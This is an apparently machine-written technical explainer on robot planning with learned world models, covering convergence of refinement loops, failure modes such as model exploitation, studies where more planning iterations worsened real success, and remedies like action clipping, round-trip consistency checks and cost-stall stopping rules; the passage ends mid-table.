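# Robot control with learned models: convergence checks, fallback behaviour and safe stopping

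## How a robot acts on a learned model, and how such a loop can fail

In robotics, a learned model is a function fitted to recorded data that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. A robot can use such a model to choose its movements. A program proposes a movement, the model predicts the outcome, a score measures how far that outcome is from the goal, and the program changes the proposal and tries again. Each pass is called a refinement iteration. Most of the trial and error happens in computation, where a bad proposal cannot damage anything. But each iteration improves the score under the model, which only approximates the robot and its surroundings. The proposals may never settle, or they may settle on a movement that works only in the prediction, and the robot still has to do something in either case.

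### What a learned model predicts

Engineers describe a robot's task in terms of a state (roughly, the positions and speeds of the robot and the objects around it), actions (the commands to its motors) and dynamics (the rule by which actions change the state). If they know the dynamics, classical planning methods can search for actions that reach the goal. Otherwise, the robot can record its own movements and their effects, and a program can fit a model to the recordings. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviews this approach. Nagabandi, Konolige and colleagues used it on a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom in *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019). They trained neural networks on less than four hours of real movement to predict the next state from the current state and an action. A planner using those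 networks could make the hand turn two loose balls around its palm.

A robot that works from camera images needs an extra stage to compress them, because predicting every pixel of the next image takes a lot of computation and is mostly unnecessary. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks together. An encoder turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a latent state, a list of 192 numbers. A predictor takes that list and an action and returns the list for the next image. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the one the encoder produces from the actual next image. Low prediction error does not guarantee a model that is useful for choosing actions, because an encoder that gives every image the same list makes every prediction perfect. *LeWorldModel* therefore adds a second training term that forces the lists to spread out.

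The user sets a task by supplying a picture of the goal, which the encoder also turns into a latent state. The predicted cost of a plan is the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and that of the goal. The true cost is how far the result is from the goal when the robot executes the plan. The two costs can differ when the model loses information that matters to the task. Maes and colleagues turned predicted latent states back into pictures for a simulated arm moving a cube. The pictures kept the layout of the scene and the cube's displacement but lost the angle of the gripper over longer predictions. A plan that ends with the gripper at the wrong angle could therefore have about the same predicted cost as one that ends with it at the right angle.

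Some systems use the model only during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts planning with agents that train on sequences generated by the model and then produce each action directly. These agents need little computation to choose an action, but their behaviour still depends heavily on the quality of the model.

### Three loops

The program refines its plan before the robot moves. It scores a sequence of future actions with the model, changes the sequence and scores it again. It receives no new measurements between iterations, so even a thousand iterations add information only about the model, not about the world.

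A robot using model predictive control replans after each action because prediction errors accumulate. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes the usual cycle: the robot estimates the current state, solves the planning problem from that estimate, applies only the first action, then measures the result and repeats. Ibarz and colleagues note that after a contact, such as a finger touching an object, the predicted and real paths can diverge quickly even if the error in any single step is small.

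Designers choose how much of a plan the robot executes before it observes again, and their choices vary. Nagabandi and colleagues execute one action. The planner in *RoboJEPA* (2026), which controls a real Franka arm, plans five steps ahead and executes two actions. In their simulated tasks, Maes and colleagues execute the whole five-step plan, which covers 25 simulation time steps, before replanning.

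Trial-to-trial correction, usually called iterative learning control, works on a longer timescale. The robot performs an entire movement, compares it with the intended one, and changes the command for the next attempt. *Learning Dynamic Rope Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control* (2026) traces the method to early work on "bettering" a robot's operation through repeated updates based on its errors. In *Differentiable Iterative Learning Control for Black-Box Position-Commanded Manipulators*, Al-Ghaili, Qasim and Almubarak (2026) tested it on a DOBOT CR3, a six-joint arm whose internal controllers the user cannot access. They fitted a simple linear model from 15 runs and did not update it afterward. On the first attempt at four test paths, the arm's average position error was 17.05 mm. By the third attempt, a conventional version of the method had reduced this to 4.50 mm,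 and their version, which also tunes the settings of the correction between attempts, had reduced it to 1.06 mm.

The drawback is that every iteration on the arm requires a full physical run, here about 20 seconds. But the prediction is easier, because the model predicts only how a change in the command will change the motion, and the program adds that prediction to the motion it has just measured. Each run provides a new starting point, which keeps the model's errors from accumulating across attempts.

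### The cross-entropy method, step by step

Many planners refine their plans with the cross-entropy method, which needs only a way to score a proposed plan, not a formula for how the score depends on the actions.

1. Draw a batch of candidate action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution, which has a mean and a spread for each action in the sequence.
2. Run every candidate through the learned model and compute its predicted cost.
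3. Keep the few candidates with the lowest cost, known as the elites.
4. Move the mean and the spread of the distribution to those of the elites, and return to the first step.

After the last round, the planner typically returns the mean as its plan. Nagabandi and colleagues give a version with a damping factor α between 0 and 1, in which the new mean is α times the elites' mean plus (1 − α) times the old mean. They contrast the method with random shooting, which draws one batch of candidates and takes the best, and which works poorly with long sequences and many joints.

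Suppose the plan is a single number, the length of a push in centimetres, and the best push according to the model is 6. The first batch is −4, −1, 1, 2, 5 and 8. The two elites, those closest to 6, are 5 and 8, so the new mean is 6.5 and the new spread (the standard deviation) is 1.5. A second batch drawn from this distribution might be 4.8, 5.6, 6.1, 6.9, 7.4 and 8.5. Its elites are 5.6 and 6.1, so the mean moves to 5.85 and the spread falls to 0.25 as the search converges towards 6. If the real object slips and needs a push of 9, all these numbers stay the same, because the search evaluates pushes only with the model.

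Real planners do this on a larger scale. In their block-pushing task, Maes and colleagues draw 300 candidates per round, keep 30, and allow up to 30 rounds, or up to 9,000 imagined plans before the first movement. *RoboJEPA* scores 4,096 candidates in each round. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for this research, explains that the mean draws the search towards plans that already score well, while the spread keeps it exploring and shrinks as the elites agree. A small spread shows only that candidates scored by the same model agree, which is not a measure of confidence in the plan. The search may also have missed the lowest-cost plan by the model's own scoring, because, as Maes and colleagues point out, the method is not guaranteed to end in the deepest valley when the cost has several.

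### Convergence, fixed point and contraction

A loop converges when the value it updates approaches a limit, so that the changes from one iteration to the next shrink towards zero. The simplest update that shows how this works is

x(k+1) = c x(k) + b

where x(k) is the value after k iterations and c and b are constants. A fixed point is a value that the update leaves unchanged. Setting x = cx + b gives x = b/(1 − c), provided c is not 1. Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the update shows that each iteration multiplies the distance to it by c. After k iterations the distance is the original one times c to the power k, and this vanishes exactly when c lies between −1 and 1. With c = 0.5 and b = 3, a start at 0 leads to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, on the way to 3/0.5 = 6.

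An update is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two starting values by at most a fixed factor below 1. Here the factor is the size of c. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeating the update converges to it from any starting value. The result also covers updates of long lists of numbers, such as a whole motor command. *End-to-End ILC for Repetitive Untrackable Tasks* (2026) derives a version for trial-to-trial control in which a matrix takes the place of c. If the norm of that matrix (the most it can stretch any list of numbers) is below 1, the commands converge. The derivation also gives a formula for the tracking error that remains after convergence, but the convergence condition does not guarantee that this error is zero.

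A common rule stops the loop when the last change falls below some threshold, but the remaining distance to the fixed point also depends on the factor c. For a positive c below 1, that distance is c/(1 − c) times the last change. After a last change of 0.1 mm, the loop still has 0.1 mm to go if c is 0.5, and 9.9 mm if c is 0.99. Small steps may therefore mean that the loop has nearly arrived or only that it is slow, and engineers seldom know c when the update contains a neural network. Lee makes the related point that a small change in the objective does not guarantee success.

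### A gripper 10 mm off target

Suppose a gripper sits 10 mm from where it should be. According to the model, one unit of command moves it m millimetres. In reality one unit moves it g millimetres. The controller measures the error e(k), divides by m to get the command that would remove it, and sends that command. The gripper then moves g/m times the error, which leaves

e(k+1) = (1 − g/m) e(k)

This is the update above with c = 1 − g/m and b = 0. The fixed point is zero error, and the loop reaches it when g/m lies between 0 and 2. With a perfect model the ratio is 1 and a single correction is enough. Four imperfect models give these errors, in millimetres:

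| Correction | g/m = 0.5 | g/m = 1.5 | g/m = 2.5 | g/m = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | −15 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −33.75 | 33.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 50.63 | 50.63 |

When the ratio of actual to predicted movement is 0.5, the gripper approaches the target gradually. At 1.5 it overshoots by less each time, and at 2.5 by more. If the ratio is negative, the gripper moves in the opposite direction from the prediction, as might happen if someone mounted its camera upside down, and every correction takes it further from the target.

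The loop tolerates large model errors. A gripper that moves 50 per cent less or 50 per cent more than the model predicts still comes within a millimetre of the target in four corrections. If the model overstates the gripper's movement, by any factor, the loop only converges more slowly, but if it understates the movement by more than a factor of two, the loop diverges. The usual remedy is to send only a fraction s of the computed correction. Each correction then multiplies the error by 1 − s·g/m, where g is the gripper's actual movement per unit of command and m is the movement the model predicts. With s = 0.5, the loop converges even when the gripper moves 2.5 times as far as predicted, and the error goes from 10 mm to −2.5 mm to 0.63 mm. No positive s makes the loop converge when the gripper moves in the opposite direction to the prediction.

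In *Quasi-Periodic Gaussian Process Predictive Iterative Learning Control*, Nigam, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) give the general form of this recursion, with matrices for the true response and the correction gain and an added term for disturbances that differ between attempts. They advise more cautious gains, such as ones that decay over time, when the true response is unknown. Lee derives a limit of the same form for gradient descent, the standard method of improving a value by stepping downhill. The step size must stay between 0 and 2/L, where L bounds the curvature of the cost. For a flying drone or a whipped rope, the true response is not a single constant, and such a condition is much harder to establish.

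### Four kinds of failure

The last two columns of the table show growth without limit, which can happen even when the model is exact. Lee gives the example of a system whose state grows by a factor a above 1 at each step unless an action counteracts it. The planner looks one step ahead and penalizes the present state and the effort, but not the next state, so its optimal action is to do nothing. With a = 1.2, a deviation of 10 becomes 12, then 14.4, then 17.3, however often the robot replans. Plan refinement can therefore converge at every step while the replanning loop diverges. A large enough penalty on the next state prevents this.

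In the gripper example, the error oscillates endlessly between 10 and −10 mm when g/m is exactly 2. Limits on movement make such oscillation common because they can cause it at other ratios too. At a ratio of 2.5, the error would grow with each correction if movement were unlimited. But suppose the arm can move at most 20 mm per correction. From an error of 10 mm, the computed command would move the gripper 25 mm, but it moves only 20 mm and ends at −10 mm. The next correction returns it to 10 mm, and the cycle repeats.

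A loop that settles in the wrong place is harder to notice. Suppose the camera adds 3 mm to every error it measures. With g/m = 0.5, the true error runs 10, 3.5, 0.25, −1.38, −2.19 mm and converges to −3 mm. There the measured error is zero, so the corrections stop with the gripper 3 mm off. A better value of m would only get it there sooner. The second correction brings the gripper within a quarter of a millimetre of the target, but later corrections move it away again.

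In the remaining failure, a plan's predicted score improves while its real outcome gets worse. Ibarz and colleagues call the cause model exploitation, in which the search over actions finds places where the model is too optimistic. This happens even though nothing in the planner is designed to look for errors. If each of 300 candidates has a predicted cost equal to its true cost plus some error, picking the lowest favours candidates whose error makes their cost look too low, and a more thorough search finds more of them. In a simulated task of steering through a door, more planning made plans worse. Ibarz and colleagues list mitigations including broad training data, retraining on cases where the model proved wrong, estimates of the model's uncertainty, shorter plans and replanning.

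A milder form, in which the score improves more than the outcome, occurs in control work outside robotics. In *Iterative Learning Control of the Cooling Rate* (2026), a study of a laser manufacturing process, an optimiser using its own simplified model steadily reduced the predicted cost to 57,676. Its best cost on the higher-fidelity model that served as the plant was 127,329, more than twice as high. Corrections that used feedback from the plant at each iteration closed the gap. On the DOBOT arm, Al-Ghaili and colleagues compared five and ten rounds of computation between physical runs. Ten rounds did better at the third attempt, but by the fifth the advantage had gone, and five rounds did slightly better on two of the four paths (0.68 mm against 0.74 mm on a helix, for example). These differences are small and show diminishing returns more than harm.

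### Three questions for every case

A program can check whether its own loop has settled by measuring the changes between iterations, which reveals both growth and oscillation. The check needs those measurements because a planner that stops after 30 rounds only because 30 is the limit may not have converged.

Shrinking changes do not show whether the loop's answer is right, because they look the same when the gripper is biased, when the planner is exploiting its model and when the loop has succeeded. Checking the answer requires information from outside the loop, such as a measurement after the movement or a reading from a second sensor with different faults.

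If either check fails or the learned loop misses its deadline, the robot needs a fallback, a behaviour that takes over from the loop. One candidate is a safe stop, which ends motion in a state that carries acceptably low risk. Lee lists a controlled stop, the remainder of an earlier plan that has passed its checks, and a simpler backup controller as options, and warns that none of them is automatically safe from every state. Repeating the last command doesn't always work either. A cart moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 25 cm to stop, so if only 15 cm remain before its safety margin, no fallback can preserve that margin.

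## A door-navigation task where more planning made plans worse

DINO-WM is a world model that predicts the output of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. In Wall, one of its test tasks, a simulated agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) used this task to measure how each refinement iteration changes a plan's real outcome. They needed a simulator because it can return the agent to exactly the same starting position after every trial. The evidence below comes from simulated tasks and one set of recorded human movements, not from a physical robot.

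### Success after every iteration

The planner was the cross-entropy method with its released settings. In each of 30 iterations, it scored 300 candidate plans with the model and refitted its distribution to the best 30. Each plan had 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicted one latent state per block. Tian and colleagues executed the mean of the distribution after every iteration, not just the last, on 148 pairs of start and goal. They also encoded the image of where the agent actually ended up and measured its distance from the goal with the planner's formula, so the predicted and true distances are directly comparable.

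The success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 iterations, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. During the standard 30 iterations, the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost rose after iteration 11. An engineer watching only the predicted cost would not have noticed the plans getting worse.

The planner found a successful plan for 122 of the 148 problems (82 per cent) at some iteration, but later iterations replaced many of these plans with failing ones, and the final plan solved only 58. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails when the agent carries it out. The term comes from adversarial examples, which are images optimised to make a classifier give them a wrong label with high confidence. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems solved at some iteration that its final plan fails to solve,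 here 64 out of 122, or 52 per cent.

In *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same curve on Wall with five sets of 50 starts. Success peaked at 57.6 per cent, also at iteration 11, and fell to 35.6 per cent at iteration 30. They picked the peak after seeing the curve, which overstates it slightly, but too little to explain the 22-percentage-point drop. Both studies used DINO-WM on the same task, so their agreement confirms the measurement but doesn't show how common the effect is. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, Zhang and colleagues found that success with DINO-WM levelled off and stayed level.

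### Why the search drifts towards the model's errors

The planner's bias towards candidates whose cost the model underestimates explains why a chosen plan does worse than predicted, but not why plans first improve and then get worse. The earlier push example shows how this can happen. The best length is 6 cm according to the model but, say, 4 cm in reality, and the cost is the squared distance from the best length. As a search moves from 0 to 4 cm, the predicted cost falls from 36 to 4 and the true cost from 16 to 0. From 4 to 6 cm, the predicted cost falls further, to 0, but the true cost rises to 4, so searching past 4 cm makes the plan worse.

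Near 4 cm the true cost is almost flat. Pushes of 3.9 and 4.1 cm have the same true cost, 0.01, but their predicted costs are 4.41 and 3.61. That difference is entirely model error, so the planner is choosing between them on error alone. Tian and colleagues looked for this shift towards selecting on model error on Wall by executing 50 candidates from a single iteration. On average, 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs at iteration 10, compared with 44 per cent at iteration 20. Increasing the number of candidates per iteration from 300 to 900 raised the final success rate from 39 to 45 per cent, which was not a significant gain.

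Low prediction error on recorded data does little to prevent bad plans. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, point out that a planning objective based only on the predicted distance to the goal does not keep plans near the actions and states in the training data. Prediction errors that are rare on the recorded data can therefore be common in the plans.

Tian and colleagues traced the model's error on Wall to a mismatch in its training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, with a normal error on its validation data, so it predicts only half the true change in position for each action. The failing plans contain actions that are too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the final success rate rose from 39 to 82 per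 cent and the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 per cent. The same fine-tuning on the uncorrected positions reached only 42 per cent success on a subset of 50 problems, so the extra training does not explain the improvement. Most of the collapse on Wall therefore comes from a fault in one data set, which makes it an unusually clear example of model exploitation and probably an unusually severe one.

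The general problem is older than these models. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained a network on data from a simulated chemical reactor and used it to plan the settings of three valves to raise the reactor's output from 100 to 130 kmol/h. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly. When they applied it to the simulated reactor, the pressure exceeded its 300 kPa limit, although the model had predicted a very different course.

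Boney and colleagues added a penalty for unfamiliar movements. They trained a second network to remove noise from recorded sequences of states and actions. Such a network changes unfamiliar sequences much more than familiar ones, so they used the size of the change as the penalty. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the penalty raised the average return of the cross-entropy method from 10,955 to 12,967, though with a spread of about 3,000 around each figure. A planner that follows the gradient of the predicted reward failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the planners did not exploit the model and the penalty made no noticeable difference.

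In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) animated the plans and saw the planner exploiting errors in the learned model. For a simulated humanoid, the planner found actions that the model predicted would let the body float in mid-air. In another task, a ball passed through the top of a cup. They also trained models to predict more steps at once. The prediction error kept falling as they lengthened this training horizon, but beyond a certain length the planner earned less reward, so the model with the smallest error was not the best one for planning.

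### Thirteen combinations of model, task and planner

Tian and colleagues repeated the test with three released world models to see how often a search discards working plans. LeWM (LeWorldModel) is from Maes and colleagues, and JEPA-WM is another model of the same general kind. Besides the cross-entropy method (CEM), they tested MPPI, a sampling planner that gives more weight to candidates with better scores instead of weighting all the elites equally.

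| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
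| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The same planner with the same type of model lost half of the problems it had solved on Wall, but none on PushT or PointMaze, where the agent finds its way through a maze. A team therefore cannot infer the risk from the planner or the type of model, and has to measure it for each task. The zero losses are out of 46 and 50 solved problems, so the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves to a target, had a loss rate close to Wall's, and no labelling fault was reported for it.

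A moderate adversarial rate can overstate the harm. In Cube, where a simulated arm moves a cube, CEM solved 152 of the 200 problems in at least one iteration, but the best single iteration solved only 68 per cent, or about 136. Some plans evidently went back and forth between success and failure. The final iteration solved 64 per cent, so the overall decline was small. On Wall, the decline is too large to be explained by chance variation between iterations.

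The test requires no training and no change to the planner. Tian and colleagues suggest running it first on about 50 separate problems. In the ten combinations where they had such problems, the results split the planners into the same two groups, above 10 per cent and below 8 per cent. The test needs a simulator or another way to repeat the same start. It measures a planner's average behaviour, so a robot cannot use it to decide whether the plan it is about to execute will work.

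### Clipping actions and scoring novelty

Many failing plans on Wall contain very large actions, which can be prevented by clipping every sampled action to the range in the training data. Clipping raised the final success rate on Wall from 39 to 52 per cent and lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 per cent. On Cube, where only 3 per cent of actions were out of range before clipping, the adversarial rate stayed at 16 per cent and success fell from 64 to 61 per cent. In TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms, clipping cut the adversarial rate from 7 to 1 per cent, but success also fell, from 77 to 70 per cent. Clipping limits only single actions, so a plan can still contain a sequence of ordinary actions whose combined effect the model predicts wrongly.

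A second remedy is to accept a plan only if it looks familiar. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on problems that CEM had already solved, where each later plan either still worked or had turned adversarial. For each score, they report the probability that a random failing plan is rated more suspicious than a random working one, so 50 per cent is no better than chance.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
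|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 51% | 55% |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 47% | 46% |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 56% | 63% |

These scores fail because they are computed from the predicted trajectory, which the planner has already optimised to end near the goal. In all but one of the failing plans on Wall and 95 per cent of those on Cube, the predicted end was as close to the training data as a real image is, so the model had predicted an ordinary scene that did not occur. Two scores based on the planned actions did slightly better on Wall, at 61 and 63 per cent, but reached at most 56 per cent on Cube.

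### The round-trip check

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan includes the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted result. Tian and colleagues used these actions to check whether each candidate plan's predicted states are consistent with them.

1. The world model predicts the latent states that follow from the candidate's five blocks of actions.
2. A small second network looks at each pair of consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions that would lead from one to the other.
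3. The program compares each estimate with the sum of the planned actions and averages the squared differences into a residual r.
4. The planner adds a multiple of r to the predicted cost and ranks the candidates by the total.

In symbols, the new cost is

c + β · (σ(c)/σ(r)) · r

where c is the predicted cost and σ(c) and σ(r) are the spreads of the two quantities among the candidates of that iteration. The ratio puts them on the same scale, which leaves β as the only setting to choose. The second network learns from real recordings, in which both the states and the actions between them are known. Training it took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and the check added 0.2 and 3.1 per cent to the planning time. The world model itself does not change.

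The second network estimates only the sum of the actions because their order can't be recovered from the start and end states alone. An agent that takes two steps right and then three steps up ends in the same place as one that goes up first, if nothing is in the way. In TwoRoom, the network's estimates explained 96 per cent of the variation in the sums, while a network trained to recover the single actions did no better than guessing their average. A check on single actions would therefore penalise good plans for differing from that average. On Wall, the check on single actions reached 64 per cent, against 76 per cent for the check on sums.

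The check only has to change the ranking of plans, so it can help even if it doesn't reliably identify bad ones. Suppose a working plan has a predicted cost of 5 and a residual of 1, and a failing plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a residual of 4. Using predicted cost alone, the planner picks the failing plan. Adding the residual with a weight of 1 gives totals of 6 and 7, so the planner picks the working plan. If the two residuals were equal, no weight would help, so the check depends on failing plans being less consistent with their own predictions.

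This was often the case on Wall, because the oversized actions added up to more movement than the predicted states showed. The final success rate rose from 39 to 76 per cent, close to the 82 per cent of the model with corrected positions, and the adversarial rate fell to 10 per cent. At iteration 20, 80 per cent of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true costs, up from 44 per cent. Success also rose from 64 to 79 per cent on Cube, and from 56 to 94 per cent for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall. Averaging over several models helped less. An ensemble of five predictors with a penalty for disagreement reached 61 per cent on Wall. In their own experiment on Wall, Zhang and colleagues raised success at iteration 30 from 35.6 to 50.8 per cent by scoring each candidate with five randomised predictions instead of one.

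On Reacher, where the actions are torques whose effects do not simply add up, the check raised success only from 37 to 41 per cent. Where the planner already had few adversarial plans, the check brought no significant gain and sometimes lowered success, from 67 to 52 per cent for JEPA-WM on PushT and from 100 to 92 per cent for DINO-WM on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues therefore advise using it only where their test finds a problem. Even with the check, success on Wall fell from 76 per cent after 30 iterations to 65 per cent after 60. More iterations give the planner more chances to find errors that the penalty misses.

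### How replanning hides the problem

Benchmarks usually let the agent replan, which can hide a bad search. DINO-WM's standard procedure for Wall also stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the decline begins. Under that procedure, Tian and colleagues measured 88 per cent success after two plans without the round-trip check and 89 per cent with it. The check helped more on the first plan, which solved 54 per cent of the problems without it and 66 per cent with it. On Cube, replanning did not make up for the bad searches, and the check raised success from 70 to 81 per cent.

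*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports how much success depends on replanning. With a small search budget, JEPA-WM solved 54.9 per cent of Wall problems with replanning and 27.1 per cent with a single plan. On PointMaze, the figures were 89.6 and 61.8 per cent. The distinction matters for a physical robot because replanning cannot undo a collision caused by the first plan.

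A low success rate may also reflect how the planner searches. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* that the usual planner draws the five actions of a block independently. The random variations in these actions largely cancel out, so only a fifth of the exploration changes the block's average action, although the training movements vary mostly in that average. When Yin and colleagues drew one action per block and held it for all five steps, DINO-WM's success rate on Wall with replanning rose from 91.3 to 98.7 per cent, with the same model and number of candidates.

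Across three models and three tasks, the change cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55 per cent of the original failures were avoidable without a better model. Yin and colleagues count two faults in that figure, missing a good plan and choosing one that the model scores too highly. Their result does not show how many failures each fault caused, but it shows that a planner can achieve a nearly perfect score on Wall with a model that has exploitable errors if it uses the model differently.

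### Planners that follow the gradient

The planners above try random variations. A gradient-based planner instead calculates how a small change in each action would change the predicted cost, then adjusts all the actions together to lower it. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested one on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. At 720 points in its runs, they executed the plan after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps, resetting the simulator each time. The robot's distance from the current subgoal after execution was 25.3, 23.0, 22.8 and 23.4, respectively. Optimism, the amount by which this distance exceeded the predicted distance, rose from 8.6 to 16.7. Almost all the real improvement came in the first ten steps, and the other eighty mainly lowered the predicted distance. Unlike on Wall, the results levelled off more than they worsened.

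Liu and colleagues then tested whether the model still ranked good plans above bad ones. At each of 300 saved states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the results with the model's ranking.

| Source of the eight plans | How often the model picked the best (chance: 12.5%) | Average optimism | Executed error of the model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | 12.0% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
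| Recorded movements | 27.0% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Learned proposals | 22.0% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model ranked recorded movements much better than chance, but its ranking was useless for plans found by a long search that optimised the model's own scores. An error that affects all candidates equally does not change their order, but a long search tends to select the actions whose scores the error improves most. The model could easily rank the recorded movements, but they were poor choices because nobody had selected them for the current goal.

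CriticJEPA therefore uses a separate network, trained on recordings, to propose plans for reaching the goal, and uses the world model mainly to choose among them. It can also refine each proposal with a few gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original. In the maze, the long gradient search solved 67.6 per cent of tasks. Choosing among proposals solved 78.7 per cent, and choosing after five refinement steps solved 89.1 per cent with about a twenty-sixth of the gradient search's computation. With one of the models, two refinement steps gave 94.7 per cent and twenty gave 90.7, so longer refinement was slightly worse even with the penalty. The method is still limited by the quality of its proposals and its model. On the hardest version of the block-pushing task it solved 22.7 per cent, although that was more than double the gradient search's 9.3.

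Another approach is to retrain the model. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared predicted and true costs for DINO-WM on PointMaze. The gap grew during gradient-based planning and stayed close to zero for CEM, which fits the zero that Tian and colleagues later found for CEM on the same task. Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining. In the first, a simulator executes the planner's plans and the results are added to the training data, so that the model learns what happens in the places the planner visits. The revised version of the paper reports that this did not improve gradient-based planning and that more data alone is not enough, although an early version had reported gains.

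The second way, adversarial retraining, needs no simulator. For each recorded step, the program finds the small change to the latent state and action that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model to predict the recorded outcome despite that change. This smooths the predicted cost, so a tiny adjustment to an action can no longer produce a large false improvement. Gradient-based planning with the retrained model matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time on six simulated tasks and a benchmark of recorded human body movements. But the changes stay close to the recordings, and this training would not obviously correct a systematic fault such as the wrong positions in the Wall data.

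Unlike some comparisons, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) found no evidence that a gradient-based planner exploited the learned model more than sampling-based planners did. The gradient-based planner starts from a sampled plan and repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem around its current plan. The task was to steer a simulated robot to goals without entering hazards. For every planner, the predicted return exceeded the actual return by about 2 or slightly more. This gap was no larger for the gradient-based planner than for CEM and MPPI at planning horizons of 10 and 20 steps, and 0.02 larger at 30 steps, well within the uncertainty.

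The shared optimism need not come from exploitation, since Younger trained the estimate of future reward to lean towards the best outcomes in the data. The set-up may also have restrained the search. The robot had only two controls, and the planner limited the size of each step, accepted only steps that improved the score under the full model, and started from a plan that sampling had already found. Without that sampled start, the same method was the most optimistic of all the planners at the two longer horizons.

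## A test of rules that decide when to stop refining a plan

If more planning makes plans worse on Wall, a planner could stop sooner, provided it can tell when to stop. A robot can't measure its success rate while it plans. It can only track the predicted cost, which keeps falling. Zhang and colleagues tested a stopping rule based on that cost. The rule saved computation on tasks where success levels off, but it stopped far too late on Wall.

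### The cost-stall rule

The rule ends a search when the predicted cost has almost stopped falling. In the main experiments, the search was the cross-entropy method.

1. After iteration n, the program averages the predicted costs of the elites to get e(n).
2. It smooths these averages with E(n) = 0.5·e(n) + 0.5·E(n−1), so that one unusual batch has less influence.
3. It computes the relative descent q(n) = (E(n−1) − E(n)) / E(n−1), the fraction by which the smoothed cost fell.
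4. It stops the search once q has been below 0.01 for two iterations in a row, but never before iteration 3. If that doesn't happen, the search ends at iteration 30.

The agent then executes the first block of actions, observes the result and starts a new search under the same rule.

Suppose the elites' average cost starts at 100, falls quickly and then stays at 42.

| Iteration | Elites' average cost | Smoothed cost | Relative descent |
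|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 44 | 62 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 42 | 52 | 0.161 |
| 5 | 42 | 47 | 0.096 |
| 6 | 42 | 44.5 | 0.053 |
| 7 | 42 | 43.25 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 42 | 42.63 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 42 | 42.31 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 42 | 42.16 | 0.004 |

The search stops at iteration 10, although the cost reaches its final value at iteration 4. Without smoothing, the search would stop at iteration 6. On TwoRoom, removing the smoothing cut the mean number of iterations from 22.0 to 16.4 and left success about the same.

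A rising cost also counts as a stall, because the relative descent is then negative. A cost that falls by 3 per cent at every iteration never triggers the rule, so the search runs to iteration 30 regardless of the real outcome.

### Tasks where success levels off

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks, all with the LeWM model, and compared it with the best fixed depth they had tried. They also tested a variant that tracks the cost of the best candidate instead of the average cost of the elites.

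| Task | Best fixed depth | Cost-stall rule | Best-candidate variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 90.0% at 30 | 88.0% at 22.0 | 89.3% at 9.3 |
| PushT | 88.4% at 30 | 87.2% at 28.3 | 87.3% at 15.3 |
| Cube | 67.3% at 10 | 63.3% at 28.1 | 63.3% at 15.8 |
| Reacher | 72.0% at 30 | 74.7% at 22.3 | 74.0% at 9.3 |

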